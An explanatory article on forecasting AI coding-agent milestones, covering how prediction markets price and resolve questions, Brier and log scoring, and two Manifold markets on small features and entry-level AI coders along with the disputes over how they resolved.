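# Forecasting how useful AI coding agents will be, and how prediction markets price the milestones

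## How a forecast of a coding milestone works

AI coding agents are programs, built on large language models, that do software work which until recently only programmers did. Since the early 2020s, people have made numerical forecasts of how good these agents will become and how soon. Some trade on prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a probability, and others state their probabilities on forecasting sites. They usually forecast the answer to a milestone question, which is about whether, when or to what extent AI will reach a stated level of ability or use, such as "Will an agent score above 90 per cent on this test by the end of next year?"

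### From issue to merged pull request

A coding agent reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns a finished change with little human guidance. It usually submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that other developers review before merging it into the shared code.

In January 2026, for example, a developer on .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, filed an issue (a written report of a fault) about the code that decodes Base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. When the text contained blanks, the decoder could reject a piece of memory that was large enough to hold the result. In the developer's example, the text held one byte of data with blanks around it, and the decoder rejected a one-byte destination as too short. A few minutes later, a maintainer assigned the issue to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, according to Microsoft's (2026) review of ten months'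 use of the agent.

After such an assignment, the agent creates its own branch of the code, opens a draft pull request, saves its edits there as it works, and requests a review at the end, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. Here it traced the fault to a calculation that counted the blanks as data, and it redirected the failing case to code that strips them out. GitHub's public record, *Fix Base64{Url} incorrectly handling small destinations when inputs contain whitespace* (2026), shows the first edits at 18:38 on 15 January and the request for review at 18:48. The agent added the tests that reviewers wanted, and a developer merged the change the next day. The repair was correct but covered only the case the agent was given. The developer who had reported the fault then found further variants of it and had to open another pull request.

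The code completion tools of 2021 to 2023, the best known being the original GitHub Copilot, handled much smaller tasks than agents do, suggesting the next line or function as a programmer typed. The programmer accepted or dismissed each suggestion, ran the tests and saw the change through review. With an agent, most of the human effort goes into describing the task and judging the result.

A detailed task description can itself steer an agent, so "little steering" is a matter of degree. In an earlier .NET repair, also recorded on GitHub (2025), the maintainer had already described the likely cause of the fault and the technique that would fix it, and asked the agent to confirm or dispute the idea. The agent confirmed it, fixed the code and added a test. Someone betting on whether agents will work "unaided" would want to know in advance whether that repair would count.

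### Three kinds of milestone

The simplest kind of milestone is a benchmark score. For coding, forecasters have most often used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that the agent receives the issue and the codebase, and its patch must pass tests that the agent cannot see. These scores are easy to look up, but they depend heavily on the tests. For example, the agent's patch for the Base64 fault would pass tests that covered only the reported fault, but would presumably fail tests that also covered the variants found later.

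A milestone can also concern the length of task an agent can finish. The research organisation METR expresses this as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete 50% of the time. A time horizon is easier to grasp than a percentage on a test, but it doesn't measure how long the agent takes or how much checking its work needs.

There is no single measure of how useful a coding agent is to working developers, and the .NET record shows how much the possible measures differ. Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers of the main .NET repository had the agent open 878 pull requests. They merged 535, or 67.9 per cent of those they had decided on, compared with 87.1 per cent for pull requests from Microsoft's own staff. Microsoft cautioned that the two groups did different work, since maintainers chose the agent's tasks and tended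 to give it the more bounded ones. The agent accounted for 22.2 per cent of all pull requests originating at Microsoft, which overstates its share of the labour for the same reason.

The merge rate also rose for reasons that had little to do with any benchmark. It was 38.1 per cent for pull requests opened before the team first set up the agent's working environment, when the agent could not build the code it was changing, and 69 per cent afterwards. Microsoft credited this preparation rather than better models. That is plausible given how basic the failure was, but newer models arrived during the same ten months, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the two effects. Greater output also meant more work for reviewers. One engineer opened nine pull requests by phone during a single flight, which he estimated created five to nine hours of reviewing for colleagues.

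Two forecasters can agree on what agents will be able to do and still give different forecasts of how useful the agents will be, because one measures usefulness by merged changes and the other by hours saved.

### How trades become a price

A binary question ends in YES or NO, and a binary market sells shares in each answer. A YES share pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a NO share does the opposite. The market's price is the price of a YES share, which people read as the market's probability that the event will happen. They read it this way because a trader who puts the chance at 75 per cent values a YES share at 0.75, expects to gain on average by buying at 0.50, and pushes the price up by buying.

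How far a bet moves the price depends on who takes the other side. On an exchange, traders mostly trade with one another through a list of standing offers, and analysts commonly use the midpoint between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell as the price, as the magazine Asterisk (2026) did in a study of market accuracy. Manifold, a site that uses play money called mana (Ṁ), fills each bet first from standing offers and then from an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares. An older Manifold help page, *Market details*, calls the program's rule CPMM, short for constant-product market maker. In its basic form, the rule keeps the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares constant, and the price is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

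Take a pool of 100 YES and 100 NO shares. The price is 100/200, or 0.50, and the product is 10,000. A trader now bets Ṁ50 on YES:

- The program turns the Ṁ50 into 50 YES and 50 NO shares, since one of each is always worth Ṁ1 together, and the pool grows to 150 of each.
- It then hands over YES shares until the product is back at 10,000. That leaves 66.7 in the pool, so the trader receives 83.3, at an average cost of 0.60.
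- The new price is 150/216.7, or 0.69.

The trader collects Ṁ83.3 if the event happens and loses the Ṁ50 if it doesn't. A trader who believes the chance is 75 per cent expects to collect Ṁ62.5 on average. If the pool had held 1,000 shares of each kind, the same Ṁ50 would have moved the price only from 0.50 to 0.52. A quoted probability therefore means little unless you know roughly how many people traded and how much they staked. Thin trading or money tied up for years can also keep a price away from what traders believe.

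### Numbers and threshold ladders

Many milestones are quantities, such as the best score on a benchmark at the end of a year. On a numeric question at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, each forecaster draws a probability distribution over a range of values by combining up to four weighted bell curves. The higher this distribution is at the actual value, the better the forecaster's score.

Markets provide the same information through a threshold ladder, a series of YES/NO questions about whether one quantity will exceed successively higher levels. Suppose traders price a benchmark score above 70 per cent at 0.90, above 80 at 0.60 and above 90 at 0.20. Subtracting neighbouring prices gives the chance of each band: 10 per cent for 70 or below, 30 per cent for 70 to 80, 40 per cent for 80 to 90 and 20 per cent for above 90. The median, which the score is equally likely to exceed or fall below,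 is between 80 and 90. It is 82.5 if the probability is spread evenly within that band.

Prices on a ladder should fall as the threshold rises. If "above 90" cost more than "above 80", a trader could buy NO on "above 90" and YES on "above 80" for less than 1 in total and be sure to collect at least 1. Traders will correct the prices only if they notice the mismatch, however. A Manifold question can have several independent answers, which is enough to build a ladder. Metaculus groups related questions on one page but scores each separately and does not require the forecasts to be consistent.

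### What people stake, and who decides

Resolution is the decision that settles a question as YES, NO, or a number, or cancels it as N/A. Whoever resolves a question applies written resolution criteria, which can be much narrower than the question's title. This is why Polymarket tells traders to read the rules before betting. The four platforms that matter most here differ in what people put at risk and in who makes the final decision on resolution.

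On Manifold, people bet with mana, which they cannot turn into cash. Anyone can write a question, and its creator resolves it, using judgement if necessary. Moderators overturn a decision only in exceptional circumstances. The creator may also trade in the market. James Grugett, one of the site's founders, recalled that nearly everyone who heard the plan at the start thought it was crazy, but he maintained that it largely works. It lets people ask about things that no official source measures, such as whether an agent's code is any good. It also means that traders are betting partly on how the creator will interpret the question.

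Metaculus forecasters state probabilities instead of trading shares at a price, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Their track records are at stake, as is prize money in some tournaments. Only Metaculus administrators resolve questions. They can declare a question Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, or Annulled when one of its assumptions no longer holds, and nobody receives a score in either case. When a Manifold market resolves N/A, the site returns the mana people staked and takes back profits from shares they had already sold.

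Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges, with trading in dollars on Kalshi and in cryptocurrency on Polymarket. Kalshi decides outcomes itself, using the rules and data source named in each contract, according to its *Market Outcomes*. On Polymarket's international site, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone may dispute it within two hours by matching the bond. After a second dispute, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the outcome. On Polymarket's separate US site, the company's staff decide outcomes, according to its *Oracles*.

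### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with YES counting as 1 and NO as 0. Lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the question resolves YES and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it resolves NO. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. (An older version adds the same gap for the opposite outcome and so doubles every figure.)

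Because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecaster who says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90 per cent raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. This method also rewards honest forecasts, but it penalises confident mistakes more severely.

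Scores from different sites are hard to compare because a site can get a low average by asking easy questions. When a critic compared Metaculus's Brier score of 0.111 with Manifold's 0.168, Grugett replied that Manifold has many personal questions, which tend to score worse than questions about science. The date of the forecast also affects the score, since prices generally move toward the correct answer as the deadline approaches. To account for this, Asterisk recorded prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled.

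This arithmetic cannot show whether a single price was right. Suppose a milestone traded at 0.70 and did not happen. The price may have been too high, or it may have been right, since events with a 70 per cent chance fail to happen three times in ten. If a rival forecaster had said 50 per cent, the rival would have given the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 against the market's 0.3, which is weak evidence that the rival's forecast was better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* likewise calls its scores "not very informative" for individual questions.

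The standard way to check whether prices near 0.70 are well calibrated is to collect many questions priced near that level and count how many resolved YES. Twenty independent questions give only a rough check, because a perfectly calibrated market would average fourteen YES resolutions and any count from ten to eighteen would be unremarkable. Coding milestones are also far from independent, since one unexpectedly strong model can pass the thresholds for several questions in the same month. For a single question, it is still possible to compare the price on a given day with the evidence traders could have looked up that day. If published scores had already passed the threshold and YES still traded at 0.30, the price needs explaining, however the question later resolved.

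## The market on whether agents could code small features by mid-2025

James Grugett's *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us* opened on Manifold in the summer of 2024, with a deadline one year away. "Us" meant the team that built Manifold, where Grugett then worked, and he would judge the answer himself. He resolved the question YES on 4 July 2025, after 334 people had traded Ṁ490,000 on it. Traders argued about the terms for most of the year and kept arguing after he announced the answer.

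### The failed attempt behind the question

The day before he wrote the question, Grugett tried to get an agent to do some of Manifold's work. He filed an issue in the site's public code and tagged MentatBot, an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and whose makers claimed the highest score on a software engineering benchmark. The bot's pull request looked impressive until he read it closely. Grugett wrote on his blog that almost every change was a little bit wrong. The bot wrote a helper function but never called it. It edited some of the right files, but also some library-like code that it should have left alone. It also introduced type errors, where code handles the wrong kind of data, and could not fix them.

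In the same post he proposed five levels of software automation, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. At level I, AI completes lines of code. At level II it writes whole functions, and he thought the best tools of mid-2024 had reached this level. At level III a person guides the AI through whole features. The person might write a paragraph of specification and then a few comments on the agent's proposed changes, finishing in fifteen minutes a feature that used to take three hours of concentrated work.

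Grugett expected this step to matter far more than the earlier ones, which he thought made experienced engineers at most twice as fast. The 4.4 million software engineers in the United States earn a total of about $500 billion a year, so doing the same work with a tenth of them would naively be worth about $450 billion. But he cared more about speed, because a team like Manifold's, with six full-time staff, could try many more ideas if each took a tenth of the time to build. He conceded that the team would then have to wait for users' reactions. A tenfold gain in coding speed may therefore not make a whole company ten times faster.

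He gave level III a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and 75 per cent within two, and he created the market on "roughly the criteria" for it. The match was loose, because his example in the post was a feature worth three hours of work, whereas the market covered "small features" with no minimum size.

### What would count as YES

The written criteria described a routine:

- Grugett gives the agent a paragraph or so describing the change he wants.
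- The agent creates a pull request on GitHub.
- He reviews it and leaves only a few comments before merging.
- The whole process takes less than 30 minutes.
- This works "fairly reliably".

In comments preserved in a January 2025 snapshot, a trader asked whether "fairly reliably" meant 75, 90 or 98 per cent, and Grugett answered 90. He would allow some general documentation to help the agent navigate the code, but not detailed instructions for the particular change. He also wanted the agent to do well on a variety of smallish requests and, ideally, to leave the code better than it was. Many of the requests would involve some refactoring, which means reorganising existing code without changing what it does.

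That was much stricter than the original text. One trader, who put the chance at about 30 per cent, called 90 per cent success a very high bar and noted that the best agents were then solving only 20 per cent of SWE-bench. The comparison was looser than the trader made it sound, because Grugett would be on hand to correct the agent, and agents get no such help on a benchmark. But a patch can also pass a benchmark's tests and still be too messy to merge.

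Other traders worried more about how the market would be judged than about the agents. One thought the question was too subjective to bet much on, because expectations would shift over the year at least as much as capabilities. Another commenter predicted outstanding successes on features that follow a common pattern and subtle bugs elsewhere, and could not tell whether Grugett would settle the market with an easy request or a hard one. Two of the earliest comments were predictions of a controversial resolution, one of them specifically a controversial YES.

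### The price and the new tools

| Date | Price of YES | Traders | Volume | Tools and models that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2025 | 72% | 203 | Ṁ160,000 | OpenAI's o1 models, from September 2024 |
| 23 February 2025 | 80% | 218 | Ṁ200,000 | Devin, on general sale from December 2024 |
| Spring 2025 | about 80%, from a trader's remark | not known | not known | Claude Code, February |
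| Last weeks before the close | 93%, from a single bet | not known | not known | GPT-4.1, April; codex-1, 16 May; Claude 4, 22 May |
| 4 July 2025 | resolved YES | 334 | Ṁ490,000 | |

Only 15 new traders joined between the January and February snapshots, while the price rose eight points. More than half of all trading came after the February snapshot, in about the last four months.

YES buyers complained from the start that the price was too low. An early buyer called it "so ridiculously wrong". Another trader was surprised that it had not risen at all after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. By late February, someone thought that Cognition's agent Devin already met the criteria, if imperfectly. In the spring, a trader called it "crazy" that the market was still at 80 per cent when agents were building small features for him almost daily. When someone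 asked whether anyone reviewed this code, he said that a peer review AI did.

The complaint about o1 is the weakest of these. A model that reasons better does not automatically find the right files in a large codebase or check its own changes, and MentatBot had failed at both. Grugett himself wrote, when introducing his own coding tool later in 2024, that language models were "not quite good enough to go off on their own". They got stuck on a type error or a test, or picked the wrong design and kept building on it, so his tool came back to the user about every 30 seconds. The market was about agents that could reach a pull request without coming back to the user like this.

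By the spring the complaint was better supported, since people were reporting real work. A trader who was certain of YES in late February could have bought at 0.80 and made 25 per cent by July, so the delay doesn't explain much of the discount. Doubt about how Grugett would judge the question might explain more. If a trader was 90 per cent sure that agents would be good enough, and thought Grugett had an 85 per cent chance of saying YES if they were and a 20 per cent chance if they weren't, the trader's probability of YES would be 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.79. A price near 80 per cent was therefore compatible with high confidence in the agents.

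A single large bet may also have kept the price up. Before January, a trader who was apparently one of Grugett's colleagues had posted a standing offer to buy up to Ṁ20,000 of YES at 60 per cent. While the offer stood, sceptics would have had to bet about Ṁ13,300 on NO to exhaust it before the price could fall below that level. That was a large sum for a market with Ṁ160,000 of trading in its first six months.

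It is also unclear whether agents were good enough before the market's last few weeks. In *What have we learned about building agentic AI tools?*, Sean Goedecke wrote that agentic coding arrived in the middle of 2025, and he called Claude Sonnet 4 the first such model "smart enough to be useful". Anthropic announced that model six weeks before the market was due to close. If Goedecke was right, the traders who paid 72 per cent in January won by betting on a tool that did not yet exist.

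### The trial pull requests

Some months before the market closed, a Manifold developer with the username ian offered to test the agents himself and suggested features that might count. One was a button for tipping the writer of a comment. Another was a button for administrators and moderators to delete spam comments, and Grugett agreed that this feature was a suitable size.

Ian was also the largest holder of YES shares. A trader called CalibratedNeutral pointed this out and asked for Grugett, or else another Manifold developer, to do the evaluation instead, because "the stakes are reasonably high for me". Ian had planned to film his attempt from scratch, but called the request reasonable. He wasn't sure Grugett, who had left Manifold by then, would want to spend half an hour on it, so he suggested that one of two other people do it, or that Grugett run the test at his new company. CalibratedNeutral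 accepted either option, provided the tester followed the criteria as Grugett understood them.

Manifold's developers ran trials anyway. Ian posted the first pull request, number 3588, and bought another Ṁ5,000 of YES. A colleague named Stephen, presumably Grugett's brother and co-founder, had produced it with two prompts in what Ian thought was less than ten minutes. It contained a type error, which a follow-up comment predicted one more prompt would fix well within the half hour. CalibratedNeutral replied that more than 30 minutes had passed since the first comment, "so this is a failure", and put Ṁ50 on NO. Ian answered that they had stopped paying attention, and that he didn't know whether Stephen had ever told the agent to fix the error.

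Grugett's criteria apply the time limit to "the whole process", which favours CalibratedNeutral. But a reading that literal would also count the time users spent on breaks. Copilot's ten-minute Base64 repair would not have qualified, because it waited overnight for a merge. A limit on the agent's running time plus the time people spent prompting and checking would have been closer to what Grugett wanted. Even under that limit, nobody had shown that the agent could fix the error.

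The next trials went better. A developer asked the background agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, to add a minimum-bet filter to the trades tab, where Manifold lists the bets on a market. The agent produced a good start in five minutes. The developer tested it, then asked for a list that keeps loading as the reader scrolls instead of one split into pages, and had the result in less than 20 minutes. The same agent then built the spam-comment deletion on the first attempt, changing about 200 lines across nine files. The developer spent a minute writing the prompt, the agent ran for five minutes, and testing took five to ten more. This trial is the best evidence for YES because Grugett had approved the task beforehand.

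### The resolution and the objection to it

When the market closed, Grugett ran his own trial. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, to add an agent template to his new company's code, for a system in which several agents divide up the work. Claude Code succeeded, and he resolved the question YES.

His explanation was more guarded than the verdict, which he thought depended entirely on the definition of a small feature. He said agents could handle small features and were "consistently successful with an iteration or two of human feedback". They usually did not finish larger tasks satisfactorily if those required significant design or keeping a lot in mind at once. Even on small features, they often wrote longer code than an expert would, duplicated code, or missed a pattern the codebase already used.

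The trader Vitor Bosshard objected that an agent template sounded like a small snippet, not a full change to what a working product does. Under the levels in Grugett's own post, a snippet would be level II automation, not level III. Bosshard added that Grugett should easily be able to give two or three better examples if agents were regularly coding features for him.

Grugett agreed that the answer "isn't obviously YES". He cited the spam-comment feature and argued that agents could now reliably make changes of that kind in an ordinary web application like Manifold, which consists of a server and a database. He wrote that he had to choose YES or NO, and that YES was the better answer. He could also have chosen N/A, but that would have been a strange way to settle a disagreement about degree. Bosshard read the other comments and accepted that they included several fully fledged features.

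Bosshard was right about the deciding trial, but the earlier pull requests justified the verdict. Grugett's announcement does not mention a pull request, the time taken or the number of review comments, and the code was no longer Manifold's. The earlier trials on Manifold's code fit the written criteria much better, although Grugett mentioned them only when challenged.

### The interests of the judge and the tester

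By the time Grugett judged the question, he was selling a coding agent. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that backed the company, lists him as the founder of Codebuff, which began in 2024 as a tool called Manicode. A trader had objected early on that Grugett's work on an agent "wildly changes the odds", because he might tune it to Manifold's code and then judge it. Grugett replied that he had not imagined building an agent when he wrote the question, and promised to apply a stricter standard if his tool proved unusually good on that codebase.

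He dealt with the problem by testing the best agent he knew of that was not his own. This makes his YES a little more believable, since the founder of Codebuff gained nothing from praising Claude Code in particular. But he still stood to gain if people believed that coding agents in general had become capable, and he picked the task himself, after the market closed, from code he knew well.

Ian's position was more awkward because he would profit directly from YES, could choose which features to try and which results to post, and knew how to phrase a request for Manifold's code. That code is public, so anyone could inspect the pull requests, and he could hardly have invented a success. But traders couldn't count attempts that nobody posted, and they had to take his word for how long he spent prompting and testing, which mattered because the market set a time limit. The most successful trader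 made Ṁ29,803, a large profit by Manifold's standards and more than the next four traders combined.

### Whether a few trials can show "regularly"

A single success is weak evidence about an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is only 1.8 times as likely to pass one trial as an agent that succeeds half the time. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent's true rate was above 90 per cent, a tester would need to see 29 successes in a row, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05.

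Adding the Manifold trials gives four reported attempts. If all four count as successes, they favour the 90 per cent agent over the 50 per cent agent by about 10 to 1. If pull request 3588 counts as a failure, the ratio drops to about 1.2 to 1, which is almost no evidence, so CalibratedNeutral's objection about a type error matters. Both calculations assume that the developers posted every attempt. If they left out failures, the evidence is weaker.

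Grugett had a better basis for his decision than these four cases, because he had worked with coding agents nearly every day for a year. His remark that they were consistently successful presumably drew on hundreds of tasks, but he did not count them. In July 2025 he recalled that Codebuff had had many uncommon faults, which together made roughly 5 to 10 per cent of tasks fail. Such faults alone would account for half or all of the failures that a 90 per cent standard allows, before counting any mistakes of judgement by the model.

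YES was a fair resolution under the original wording. It is harder to justify under Grugett's later clarifications, because nobody measured a 90 per cent success rate, and agents that duplicate code and miss existing patterns do not leave a codebase better than they found it. The trader who expected standards to change during the year was right, although they seem to have loosened, when one might have expected them to rise as the tools improved. Manifold's *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, which had a somewhat more demanding job description, resolved NO six months later.

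### The follow-up forecasts

Grugett wrote that he would have to think carefully so as not to set the next milestone too low. He soon opened another market, this time on coding-agent forecasts from his blog. The blog post that marked Codebuff's first year, published that month, contains seven of them:

- Systems of several cooperating agents will win.
- Agents that learn as they work will become standard.
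- Agents will more often propose tasks to the user, instead of waiting for prompts.
- Agents will test the product themselves and commit their changes without a person.
- Agents that improve themselves recursively will start working, and all the top agents will be of this kind.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, will gain a decisive lead in model quality.
- The choice of model will matter less than the network of agents built around it.

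Codebuff had released its own multi-agent system two days before the post, so the forecast at the top of the list also promoted its product. The forecast has still held up fairly well. In September 2025 Codebuff reported that its multi-agent design had beaten Claude Code, though in its own evaluations. Its competitors provide better evidence. According to *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of the year's coding tools, by the end of 2025 the leading agents handled longer problems with several sub-agents, typically one that started the work and tracked progress and others that carried out separate tasks.

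The forecast about committing changes without a person had only partly come true by early 2026. Copilot could write and run tests for .NET, but the project's maintainers still decided what to merge. xAI did not have the predicted lead when Goedecke surveyed the field after OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. He rated that model the best for agentic work. The forecast about xAI also fits poorly with the one after it, since a decisive lead in models is less valuable if the choice of model matters less.

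Most of the seven would be at least as hard to judge as "regularly". Grugett didn't say how to measure whether a design would "win" or whether learning on the job would be "standard", but for the original question he had given a time limit and, when a trader pressed him, a success rate.

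## The market on entry-level AI coders by 2026

On 6 January 2026, six months after Grugett's YES, another Manifold user, vluzko, resolved *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?* NO, having decided that AI could not yet stand in for a newly hired programmer. Vluzko had opened the market almost four years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and 146 people had traded Ṁ26,000 on it. A trader called AdamK protested that agents had already met the written criteria. The two largely agreed on what agents could do but disagreed about what the question had meant.

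### What an entry-level coder had to do

By an entry-level coder, vluzko meant an AI that takes tasks described in ordinary language, such as emails, issues or a specification, and goes through the full "just out of undergrad" coding loop:

- It makes its own branch or copy of the code.
- It edits the code and writes tests.
- It submits pull requests.
- It goes back and forth with managers about testing and requirements.

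An AI that needed specially built tools, such as tools for working with a project's automated tests, would still count. But vluzko did not specify how large the tasks had to be, what success rate was required, or what evidence would settle the question.

Traders tried to fill these gaps in the comments. By the spring of 2023, one had asked whether several models could divide up the loop, and vluzko said yes. About a year later, a trader called Thomas42 asked how well the AI had to do the work, since a programmer could already hack together something that did it badly. Another commenter suggested requiring that many companies start giving AI the tasks they once hired graduates to do. This would allow the AI to be somewhat worse than a graduate, because it would be much cheaper. Vluzko set a stricter standard, "As well as an entry-level coder," and added that the most straightforward route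 to YES would be tech companies starting to use AI for entry-level work.

Someone called that nebulous and expected some companies to soon have complete AI loops that worked poorly and helped programmers without replacing them one for one. This described what followed well. In 2025, Microsoft's .NET maintainers were assigning issues to Copilot and merging about two-thirds of its pull requests, but the maintainers chose the tasks and checked the work.

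In March 2025 the trader Isaac King asked again how good the AI had to be, because existing AIs could already do all this, "just not very well". Vluzko replied that existing AIs "cannot already replace entry-level coders". Manifold then added an AI-written summary of this reply to the question's description. Vluzko had been describing the models of March 2025, but the summary defined existing AIs as "current generation models available at the time of resolution" and excluded them from counting as replacements for entry-level coders. Read literally, this ruled out every model that could have qualified.

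Nobody relied on the summary in the later dispute, but it stayed in the description until the end. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander found having language models write resolution criteria the most interesting proposal in this area, because they would list every edge case. He also joked that it would be fun the first time one hallucinated. Traders in Vluzko's market had been betting under something close to that for ten months.

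### How the price moved

| Date | Price of YES | Traders | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | 50% | 108 | Ṁ8,199 |
| 4 April 2025 | 60% | 127 | Ṁ15,000 |
| 7 April 2025 | 72% | 128 | Ṁ16,000 |
| 12 July 2025 | 67% | 128 | Ṁ16,000 |
| 6 December 2025 | 36% | 142 | Ṁ24,000 |
| 14 December 2025 | 25% | 145 | Ṁ25,000 |
| 6 January 2026 | resolved NO | 146 | Ṁ26,000 |

At the start of 2025, traders considered this milestone harder than the one about small features. They put Manifold's entry-level question at 50 per cent. Two weeks earlier, Grugett's question about small features had stood at 72 per cent, even though its deadline was about six months sooner.

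The spring peak came from very little trading. The price rose twelve points in three days in April, while one new trader joined and volume grew by roughly Ṁ1,000. Over the next three months no new traders joined and the rounded volume did not change, even though Anthropic released Claude 4, OpenAI released codex-1 and Grugett resolved his market YES. The 67 per cent that Manifold showed on 12 July therefore mostly reflected April's trading and is poor evidence of what traders thought of the new tools.

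The price fell once people started trading again. Between July and early December, 14 traders joined and volume grew by about Ṁ8,000. Nearly a third of that was one bet of Ṁ2,500 on NO, from a trader who wrote that "we still do not have the full loop" and called going back and forth with managers "a deceptively high bar". In a small pool that would hold 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares at even odds, the basic market-maker rule means a bet of that size would move the price from 67 per cent to about 9 per cent. The price on Manifold was still 36 per cent on 6 December, so either standing offers absorbed part of the bet or other traders bought YES afterwards.

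One commenter in those months argued for YES. Tasks get rearranged, the commenter wrote, and some junior jobs no longer exist because a senior developer with an agent can do everything the business would have needed the junior for, at no extra effort. If so, companies could stop hiring juniors before any AI could match one. That might have satisfied vluzko's remark about tech companies, but it would not have shown that an agent could go through the loop with a manager, since in this account the senior developer steers the agent.

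The March clarification affected the price less than one might expect. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critique of the site, warned that subtle clarifications by a question's author can cause huge swings in probability. In this market, the question's author told traders that the best models were not good enough, but a month later the price was higher than in January. Anthropic had released Claude Code in between, which may have outweighed the remark. Traders may also have reasoned, correctly, that the models' shortcomings in March did not settle how good they would be in December.

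### The dispute over the NO

Vluzko explained the resolution by saying that the milestone felt "incredibly close", but that they saw little benefit in giving Claude Code "a junior dev amount of work" and only reviewing the result. Vluzko thought the milestone might be reached the next year.

AdamK replied that this was not the criterion vluzko had written. AdamK argued that "just out of undergrad" is not an especially strict standard, and that an AI could meet it without beating junior developers at everything or matching the best new graduates. Working with a model involves a different kind and frequency of interaction than working with a colleague, but AdamK did not think the best AI setups were worse than the median new graduate. AdamK added that if vluzko had meant to judge by personal usefulness, the description should have made that clear.

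AdamK had also run the question through the research tools of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three gave answers saying that Claude Opus 4.5, running in Claude Code with the right connections to other software, was enough for YES, though the answer from Google's Gemini was hedged. These answers are modest evidence of how the description reads to an outsider, but hardly evidence of whether the agent could do the job, since none of the three tools had tested it.

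Vluzko conceded that one could read the question as meaning something other than "I am indifferent between an AI and a new entry-level coder", but pointed out that traders had had almost four years to ask for clarification. Vluzko asked why AdamK, if he thought the answer was YES, hadn't said so when coding agents took off or asked why the price was so low. Vluzko saw no good reason to stop for a discussion when the market and the creator strongly agreed.

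AdamK answered that traders are entitled to rely on the criteria and should not have to ask the creator to apply them. Manifold's rules give both sides some support. Its *Guidance for running a market* says creators should clarify criteria that are too vague, but its FAQ tells traders to write to the creator if they believe a closed market has met its criteria.

AdamK was right that the test vluzko applied was new. It was stricter than the loop in one respect, because the loop allowed the AI to discuss testing and requirements with managers, while vluzko wanted to do nothing but review. Few managers could treat a graduate that way in the first months of a job. But AdamK had the weaker case on the general standard. Vluzko had written at least a year and a half earlier that the AI must be as good as an entry-level coder, and an agent that merely completed each step would not have met that standard.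 But vluzko wrote this in a comment and never added it to the description, where someone who wasn't watching the market closely would have seen it.

### Isaac King's trial

In the discussion, King came closest to running a test. In the second week of December he reported that he had spent over $200 trying to get Claude to build a full project, and that it had failed. He wrote that anyone he would want to hire as a junior developer could have done the task easily. He had opened a separate Manifold market on whether he would manage to "vibecode" the project (build it by prompting an AI). The price of vluzko's question fell from 36 to 25 per cent in the week his comment appeared on Manifold, although only about Ṁ1,000 was traded.

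AdamK responded by imagining that King had hired human engineers for the same task at the end of 2019, before AI tools could help. They would be Americans who graduated in computer science that year and were working full time as software engineers within a year. They would get the same specification, feedback about as often as King gave it to Claude, and 80 hours. AdamK called 80 per cent "a very, very generous upper bound" on the share who would have succeeded, and concluded that the trial was informative about the limits of current models but not very informative about how the question should resolve.

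That reply weakens King's evidence but doesn't eliminate it. If 80 per cent of graduates would succeed, an AI at their level would fail 20 per cent of such projects. If an AI well below their level would fail 90 per cent, King's result would be 4.5 times as likely if Claude was well below the standard as if it met it. If only half the graduates would succeed, the ratio drops to 1.8, which is weak evidence from a single project.

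The trial is limited in two other ways. King noted that Anthropic had released another Claude model since his attempt, presumably Opus 4.5, on which AdamK's case rested. He had heard that it was not much better, but he had not repeated the trial with it. King also tested a full project, whereas the loop in the description gives a new employee tasks one at a time inside a codebase that other people maintain. On the other hand, King's budget was tiny compared with the cost of hiring. Spread over AdamK's 80 hours, $200 comes to $2.50 an hour, so a company might well accept an AI that failed more often than a graduate. The commenter who had proposed that weaker standard two years earlier had made the same point, but vluzko did not adopt the standard.

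### The two wordings side by side

| | Small features (Grugett) | Entry-level coder (vluzko) |
|---|---|---|
| Work | A small change described in "a paragraph or so" | Tasks from emails, issues or a specification, of no stated size |
| Human help | "Only a few comments", in under 30 minutes overall | Discussion with managers, with no limit |
| Standard in the description | "Fairly reliably" | The full "just out of undergrad" loop |
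| Standard in the comments | 90 per cent success | "As well as an entry-level coder" |
| Main evidence at resolution | A trial with Claude Code and earlier pull requests | Vluzko's own experience with Claude Code |
| Result | YES, 4 July 2025 | NO, 6 January 2026 |

The two descriptions list almost the same steps, so most of the difference in the results comes from the words "small features" and "entry-level coder". Grugett had to decide whether agents could do a certain kind of task, while Vluzko had to decide whether they could replace a worker who also has to handle tasks that turn out to be larger or vaguer than expected.

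Judging by their reasoning, the two judges would probably have agreed on either question. Grugett admitted that agents usually failed at larger tasks that needed significant design, which might have been enough for NO if the standard had been parity with a human employee. Vluzko's complaint was about "a junior dev amount of work", and an agent could fall short of that while still doing well on one small feature at a time. A trader could therefore have agreed with both resolutions without contradiction.

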